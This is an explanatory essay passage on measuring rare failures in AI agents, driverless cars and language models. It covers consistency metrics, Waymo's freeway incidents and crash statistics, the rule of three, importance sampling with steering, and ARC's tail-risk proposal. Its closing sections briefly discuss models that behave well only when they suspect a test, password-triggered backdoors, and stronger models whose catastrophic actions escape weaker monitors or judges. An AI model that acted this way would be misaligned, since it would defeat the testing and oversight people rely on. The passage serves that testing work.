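$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. For a task solved in 8 of 10 runs, this is $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$.

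| Successes in 10 runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, because the measure ignores whether the result is good. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task drops to zero. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. They suggest another reason, which is that larger models have more ways to approach a task. Using only five runs also inflates the scores. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, its score over five runs will average about 0.49 instead of the true value of 0.36.

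Someone who relies on an agent cares more about whether it will succeed every time than whether it can succeed once. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts. If an agent has an 80% success rate and its runs are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

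Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the researchers reword the instructions, robustness is 0.9. Predictability measures how well the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The agent states its confidence after each task, and predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of those statements. An agent that is 90% confident and fails gets 0.19 for that task.

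Safety depends on how often an agent breaks rules, such as those against unauthorised changes, and how serious the violations are:

$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

Rabanser and colleagues' safety score weights violations by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. The scale treats the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, which is far too narrow a range for losses with a long tail. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three parts, so that good averages do not hide severe failures.

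Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Across models released over 24 months, the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and they often failed at tasks they had previously completed. Most coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success more closely, but on GAIA some of the newest were worse at telling their successes from their failures. The most recent models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

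These tests cover everyday disturbances better than extreme ones. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so a failure that happens once in a thousand runs has only a 12% chance of appearing. Rabanser and colleagues also used one software set-up per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. Models released since mid-2026 may do better, especially in the areas that were already improving.

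In METR's tests, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is always much shorter than its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a half-life of about 4.9 hours (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reports METR's data as of October 2026.

METR had last updated those data in May. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In January, METR (2026) said its collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Adding longer tasks would raise the 16-hour limit but would not show whether agents are dependable, since even the 80% threshold allows one failure in five.

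### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. At the launch, a Waymo engineering director said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and both caused problems within a year.

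In April and May 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger said that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

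On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

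Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would not include them. The DMV was concerned about the workers and equipment in those zones. A car could enter closed lanes at freeway speed many times without harming anyone and then kill several people, so a record without injuries is weak evidence of safety.

As in the San Francisco blackout, the conditions in which the cars failed were easy to foresee, and here Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. The fix may have failed because construction zones vary in their cones, signs, vehicles and road layouts, so a repair that works on the scenes from May might not work on a new one in November. Three cars entered the same closure, which also suggests a shared fault. But outsiders can't calculate a failure rate unless Waymo publishes how many closures its cars handled correctly.

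### What tests of rare cases miss

Tests of rare cases in image recognition can quickly become outdated. ImageNet-C, introduced in 2019, adds 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, to ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A, introduced the same year, is a collection of real photographs that one standard model had got wrong. Another typical model of the time recognised only about 2% of them. By 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which had trained on a far larger set of images from the internet, recognised about 77%, and later models passed 90%. This was real progress, but the photographs were chosen from the mistakes of a 2019 model, so a newer model can do well on them and still have weaknesses that ImageNet-A doesn't test.

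Once a rare case is in a benchmark, developers can collect similar examples and train on them, as they did with the cyclone database. This makes systems better at that case, but it also makes the benchmark a poorer test of how a system responds to something new.

Sun and colleagues got around this by removing a known event from the training data, so that the event was new to the model. This method takes a lot of computing. Each of their 25 models took about a week to train on four specialised chips, and a large language model would need far more computing. Researchers would also have to find every trace of the event in text drawn from much of the internet, and they can only remove events they have thought of.

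Averaging results across rare conditions can also hide where a system fails. Suppose two systems each succeed in 90% of cases across ten equally common rare conditions. The first succeeds 90% of the time in every condition, while the second always succeeds in nine and always fails in the tenth. Anybody who meets the tenth condition would be much safer with the first system. WeatherGen's 21% advantage on heat records is also an average, and it falls to 1 or 2% in Australia and the southern hemisphere outside the tropics.

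Even an average score for extreme events alone can hide errors in predicting their most dangerous part. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in a global climate simulation, so they barely affect a global score. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and another AI model, FourCastNet 3, had very similar global scores, while GenCast scored about 3 to 5% better around cyclones. Yet for roughly the first six days of a forecast, GenCast underestimated the storms' peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did, so an emergency planner who chose it for its cyclone score would have received worse warnings of wind strength.

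## How much testing would show that a failure is rare enough?

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, engineers need about three million uses without a failure. Testing on this scale can establish moderate reliability, but not the levels that aviation authorities expect of aircraft. Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough to show that they are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not far enough to show that they are in fewer fatal ones.

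### The rule of three

A system that fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -3.00$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

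Under the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000, and each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, as Ladkin (2015) shows for safety-critical programs in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. At 95% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.7 if the trials include one failure and 6.3 if they include two.

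Suppose a regulator wants fewer than one failure in 1,000 trials and demands 3,000 trials without a failure as evidence. A system that meets this standard can easily fail the test.

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A developer who wants to be confident of passing therefore needs a system many times better than the regulator requires.

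### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, the usual target for a critical system is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not excessive, because a system that just meets the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

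By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 100 copies at once would cut the time to 3,400 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such reliability, and they examine several possible ways around the problem.

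One way to estimate a very low failure rate is to extrapolate from the effect of repairs. As programmers remove bugs, the failure rate falls, and a statistical model can project the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second, fell to one in a billion. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years.

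Engineers can have separately written programs vote, but testing can't establish that the programs fail independently. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of finding no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

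Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could verify the aviation target in a little over a year. Software that answers separate requests has some of this advantage because its developers can run many copies in parallel. But a person or a program must also check every answer. Showing that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer less than once in a billion requests would take 3 billion checked answers, which is eight years of traffic for a service that handles a million requests a day.

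### Even odds of lasting as long again

By the rule of three, a system with a failure rate above the bound would probably have failed during the test. The rule does not give the probability that a system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to address the more direct question of how long a system that has run without failure is likely to keep working.

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a description of what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Let $\lambda$ be the number of failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini start from a flat prior, which treats every value of $\lambda$ from zero upwards as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the updated probability density for $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours over all these possible rates gives

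$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. It has a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000 hours and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion.

The flat prior is a strange way to represent ignorance. Under it, a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour is as likely as a rate between 0 and 1, so almost all the weight before the test is on very unreliable systems. It also isn't a true probability distribution, because its total is infinite instead of 1. Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic. An alternative that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude produces no usable answer after a clean test, because it gives weight to ever smaller failure rates without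 limit.

Setting limits on the possible rates makes that alternative usable. Suppose an engineer thinks the failure rate is equally likely to fall in each of the nine tenfold ranges between one failure in 10 hours and one in 10 billion hours. She is then 11% confident, before any testing, that the system meets the aviation target. Testing it for 1,000 hours without a failure raises her confidence to only 15%.

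Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with other priors. In their example, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, someone must have given it a 46% chance before the test, so almost all the confidence comes from the prior.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for the injury rate would take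 3.9 million miles without an injury.

No real fleet will be perfect, and once there are some crashes, the mileage depends on how much safer the cars are. If human drivers have a rate of $\lambda_h$ per mile and the driverless cars have a lower rate $\lambda$, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{2.49}{\lambda_h-\lambda}\right)^2$$

The 2.49 combines 95% confidence with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need 11 billion miles, and one with 5% fewer would need 215 billion. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, large improvements are much easier to prove. The formula becomes unreliable when only a few deaths are likely, but by an exact calculation, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers within about 580 million miles.

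### What Waymo's record supports

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

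Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using police crash reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025) uses this approach and is peer-reviewed, though Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who wrote it, work for Waymo. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

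Independent researchers have reached similar results. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports its study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

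Philip Koopman objects that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. He estimates that about half of the company's mileage in California is driven without passengers. But crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and airbags in a Waymo inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Another objection is that "human drivers" includes drunk and distracted ones. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether Waymo improves on present traffic, but it doesn't show that its cars drive better than a careful person.

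The comparison also leaves out some harm because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, to match the way police reports count vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash that this rule seems to exclude. In October 2025 a Waymo car entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In most of the other serious crashes the article reviews, though, human drivers were clearly at fault. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

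The evidence is therefore strong for injuries on city streets, but not for deaths. Although 271 million miles is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, that figure assumes no deaths. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither directly Waymo's fault. One researcher he interviewed calculated that this was a higher death rate than the American average of one per 80 million miles. But two crashes are far too few to support that conclusion, because they are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a range that easily includes the American average. Even if no more fatal crashes had occurred by June 2026, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human average.

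Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to Zipper that the rate of serious injuries is already about a tenth of human drivers'. That makes a lower death rate likely, if deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply only about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. If both fatal crashes are among the three, deaths make up an unusually large share, although chance could easily explain this.

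### Software updates and new conditions

All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make a program. For critical systems, he says, the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. Koopman similarly wants robotaxi companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were passing stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, suggested that a faulty update might be the cause.

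Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them up would leave too few for each. This matters more for deaths than for injuries. Waymo's total grew from 127 million miles in September 2025 to 271 million in June 2026, or about 16 million a month. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over a month's miles, and Waymo has about 11. If an update made its cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo could see that in its injury figures within weeks. But at the same pace, a new version would take 17 months to drive 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo will probably have replaced it by then.

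Conditions also change. Ladkin says that past inputs must have exactly the same distribution as future ones. In his example, some critical programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop doing their normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. Years of clean records would be useless to a customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning at all, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

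Waymo's figures cover city streets with little snow, so they could not have been used to predict how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that per-mile comparisons are valid only between similar places and operating conditions. The human standard also changes over time, as the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

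A fleet's miles are also not always independent trials. In a citywide blackout like San Francisco's, the whole fleet faces the same hazard at once, so the number of trials is closer to the number of blackouts than to the number of miles. A record of 271 million miles may include very few blackouts.

### When severity has a long tail

A bound on how often failures happen does not limit how much harm they do. If the worst failure costs $c$ and has not happened in $n$ uses, the rule of three allows it to add as much as

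$$\frac{3c}{n}$$

to the expected harm of each use. Consider System B again, whose minor failures cost an average of 0.001 per use and whose rare catastrophes cost 100,000. After a million uses without a catastrophe, its average loss will have settled near 0.001 and will look stable. But catastrophes could still add up to 0.3 per use, which is 300 times as much. If one happened on the next use, the average would jump to 0.101. It would take 300 million uses without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 0.001. If nobody can put a limit on $c$, no number of clean trials can put a limit on the expected harm.

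A good average can hide this danger. Telephone switches in the US Bell system were allowed at most three minutes out of service a year, and Littlewood and Strigini report that the switches apparently met this target until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Waymo's safety measures have a related weakness. They count crashes, not victims, so a crash that killed ten people would count the same as one that seriously injured a single person.

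### Combining tests with evidence about the design

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone. They also know how a system works, who built it and how similar systems have performed, and in Bayesian terms this knowledge can justify a more favourable prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but doubt that the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a development method has produced $n$ systems and all of them met their targets. For someone with no other information, the chance that the next one will succeed is

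$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes out of ten, the calculation gives an 8% chance that the new system falls short. It assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

Airliners are the best argument for trusting engineers' judgement. Aviation authorities set no numerical reliability target for software, because no method could verify one, and require good development practice instead. Littlewood grants that the service records of recent civil aircraft later supported the claims made for them. A system can therefore be extremely reliable even if nobody could prove it in advance. But Littlewood also cites the Ariane 5 rocket, whose equally competent engineers judged wrongly.

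Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs and small changes to trusted ones, since both make past experience a better guide. Neural networks are far from simple, and retraining one can alter any part of its behaviour. Developers can also use simulations and other methods that need fewer trials, but these add assumptions. Waymo, for example, simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurate the simulation was.

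Littlewood describes a more promising combination, in which a simple backup protects a complex main system. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a main safety system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Engineers can test the main system and try to prove mathematically that the backup has no faults. If the proof is right, the two never fail together. If it is wrong, the cautious assumption is that the backup fails whenever the main system does. Then

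$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{main system fails}) \times P(\text{backup is faulty})$$

If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault, both fail once in a million demands. Showing that rate with 99% confidence by testing both systems together would take 4.6 million demands without a failure, while showing the main system's own rate takes 46,000.

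The multiplication assumes that a fault in the backup is no more likely when the main system is prone to fail. This is easier to believe than the claim that two complex programs fail independently, but it would be false if both design teams shared a misunderstanding. The proof also needs a correct description of what the backup must do. A proof that a driverless car will always stop when it cannot interpret a situation would not have prevented the freeway crash, because the stopped Waymo was the hazard.

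## How can failures too rare to observe be measured?

Researchers can measure a failure that ordinary testing would almost never produce by deliberately making it more common, then correcting the count for that change. They can also break the rare event into a chain of likelier ones, or estimate its probability from a network's internal workings without producing it. The first method already works on small, openly available language models, but estimates from internal workings have so far succeeded only on tiny or untrained networks.

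### What plain sampling costs

The rule of three gives an upper bound when a test finds no failures. Measuring a failure rate is harder, because the test has to produce enough failures to count. If a system fails with probability $P$ and engineers run $N$ independent trials, the typical error of their estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{P\,N}}$$

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes a million trials if the failure rate is one in 10,000, and 100 million if it is one in a million. For a language model, a person or an automated grader must also judge every answer.

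### Importance sampling

Importance sampling concentrates the trials where the failures are. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the system produces output $x$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the sum of $p(x)h(x)$ over all outputs. Multiplying and dividing by a second distribution $q(x)$, called the proposal, leaves the sum unchanged:

$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

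The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from $q$, so a tester can choose a proposal distribution $q$ that produces failures often and count each failure as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. A failure that is 5,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$ counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and the proposal makes every failure 5,000 times more likely, so that it fails half the time. Each trial then adds either 0 or 0.0002 to the count, with equal probability. The average is 0.0001, the true rate, and the standard deviation of a single trial is also 0.0001. Averaging $N$ trials divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$, so 100 trials give an error of 10%, while plain sampling needed a million trials for the same error.

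An ideal proposal would need only one trial to measure the failure rate, but building it requires already knowing that rate. It would produce only failures, in their natural proportions, so every output would have the same correction factor, equal to the failure rate.

### Proposals that miss a way of failing

The formula works only if the proposal can produce every failure that the original system can. Suppose a system has two ways of failing, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the proposal produces the first in half of its samples and never produces the second. The estimate quickly settles on one in 20,000, which is half the true rate. Repeated tests give nearly the same estimate, so the results show no sign of the error.

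A proposal that almost never produces the second failure usually gives an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high. If the failure turns up once in a million trials, each occurrence counts as 50 failures. Out of a thousand tests of 1,000 trials each, about 999 would give half the true rate, and one would give about 5%, which is 500 times too high. The average over all thousand tests is correct, even though each individual estimate is wrong.

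A common protection is to mix the original system into the proposal. If the original system supplies half of the outputs, no correction factor can exceed 2, and freak results like the 5% disappear. But failures that the rest of the proposal misses are still about as hard to find as under plain sampling.

Engineers have used the same idea to test driverless cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to cause a crash. They then corrected for how rarely ordinary drivers behave that way, and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than normal driving. The University of Michigan's Mcity test centre has since built the approach into a proposed safety assessment, though Waymo's published safety record is still based on real miles. The correction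 is only as accurate as the model of how people drive, and a simulation that leaves out blackouts can't show how a fleet behaves in one.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can respond safely to the same query thousands of times and then harmfully once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour. Testing each query only once reveals very little about this probability.

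In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 313 harmful questions, using no tricks to get round the refusals that developers had trained into the models. They first collected one answer per question, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers per question with the usual randomness. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

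| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one likeliest answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per question.

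Some of the rise could come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that was always safe would appear to fail on 63% of the questions. But the same judge flagged Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of the questions, so its false alarm rate on that model's answers can't be much above one in 50,000. Unless the judge errs far more often on Llama's answers, most of the 74% reflects real failures.

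### Steering a model towards failure

To measure these probabilities with little computation, Angell and colleagues needed a proposal that often gave harmful answers but otherwise resembled the original model. They made one by steering, which means shifting a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to make a chosen behaviour more likely. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but those answers are less like the original model's harmful answers, so the correction factors vary more and the estimate gets noisier.

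To deal with this, the researchers let the original model influence the choice of each word, and had it finish each answer after the steered model had begun it. They tried different settings on a tenth of the questions and kept the combination that should give the least noisy estimates.

Sharing the choice of each word between models limits the correction factor less than mixing whole answers does. If the original model has half the weight in each choice, the factor can double with every word, so it has no practical limit over a long answer. Switching early to the original model alone helps, because the words it then generates leave the factor unchanged.

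On most questions, 1,000 steered answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their experiments, Angell and colleagues found that steering reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Steering helped more with flattery, which was the rarer fault.

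This is far less than the 10,000-fold saving in the ideal case, because a steered model doesn't produce harmful answers in their natural proportions. The experiment also can't show how well the method works on much rarer failures, because it relied on plain sampling for comparison. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%, and the comparison left out questions for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too rare to check by plain sampling in practice.

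A precise estimate for one question may matter less than it seems, because small changes in wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the questions 25 times each. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully when asked one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance when asked the worst paraphrase of it. The researchers therefore used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from a sample of wordings to unseen ones.

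The method needs access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model unless the developer cooperates. It has been tried only on single answers from models that don't reason at length first. Applying it to an agent would also require a simulated user or environment, and the correction factors would multiply over every turn.

### When the judge is wrong

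Importance sampling estimates how often the judge flags an answer, including when the judge is wrong. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million, and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000. The estimate will be about 101 in a million, a hundred times too high. Further sampling will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Few answers are flagged, so people can read them to correct for false alarms. Missed harms are a worse problem, because nobody reviews the answers that passed. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, the estimated probability of that harm will be zero however many samples the testers draw. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that escape detection. Judges are most likely to miss rare failures, because their developers have few examples to train or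 test them on.

### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a good proposal distribution from the start. Multilevel splitting instead approaches the failure in stages, using a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing. In a driving simulation, for example, the score could be how close the car comes to hitting something.

Suppose the failure has a probability of one in a million. The tester runs a few thousand random trials, finds the score that the top tenth exceeded, and discards the rest. She copies the survivors until she has as many trials as before, then alters each copy at random, rejecting any change that would take it back below that score. The altered copies are now a fresh sample of the trials that get at least this close to failure. A tenth of them will pass some higher score, and she repeats the process from there. After six rounds the survivors are failures:

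$$P(\text{failure}) = P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\dots\times P(L_6\mid L_5) = 0.1^6$$

Here $L_1$ to $L_6$ are the events of passing each successive score. Measuring a one-in-ten event takes few trials. If the rounds were independent, 5,400 trials in each, or 32,400 in all, would estimate the failure probability to within 10%, while plain sampling would take 100 million. In practice the method needs more than 32,400 trials, because copies need many alterations before they stop resembling the trial they came from.

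The method works badly when there are no intermediate scores to guide it towards a failure. For example, if somebody has hidden a password in a model that makes it misbehave, an input with almost the right password may bring the model no closer to misbehaving than one with a completely wrong password.

### Estimating a failure without producing it

Some failures may be impossible for any search to find. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a particular output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. But someone who knows how the function works can treat its outputs as random and estimate the probability as one in 2²⁵⁶.

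In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argued for estimating the chance of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without needing an input that triggers it. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when an action is extreme in 20 ways at once, and researchers find the internal feature that drives each one. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of a reported catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

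The example also shows the main danger, which is that the features may not activate independently. If one plan inside the model activated all 20 together, the probability could be as high as one in 100. The same kind of common-cause failure defeated the voting programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and an estimator that multiplies probabilities has to account for it. In a small example from ARC, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and checks whether the two results match, which they always do. But a method that models one layer at a time, and can't capture the function, treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

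ARC's main concern is a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model might fail to recognize a test only once in a trillion inputs, too rarely for testers to catch it. A harmless model would be very unlikely to cause an elaborate catastrophe by accident, so even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe could be enough to distinguish the two. Rough estimates matter because accurately estimating how often an arbitrary program gives a particular output is at least as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

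The proposal still depends on a detector and on a choice of inputs. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a weaker, trusted AI could act as the detector if it had extra time and could question the stronger model. This fails if the stronger model can take catastrophic actions that the weaker one can't recognise. The estimate also applies only to the input distribution that the researchers specify. They can widen it, for example by adding random noise, but a model that acts catastrophically only after one particular event would still look safe if the testers can't imitate that event.

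### Tests on very small language models

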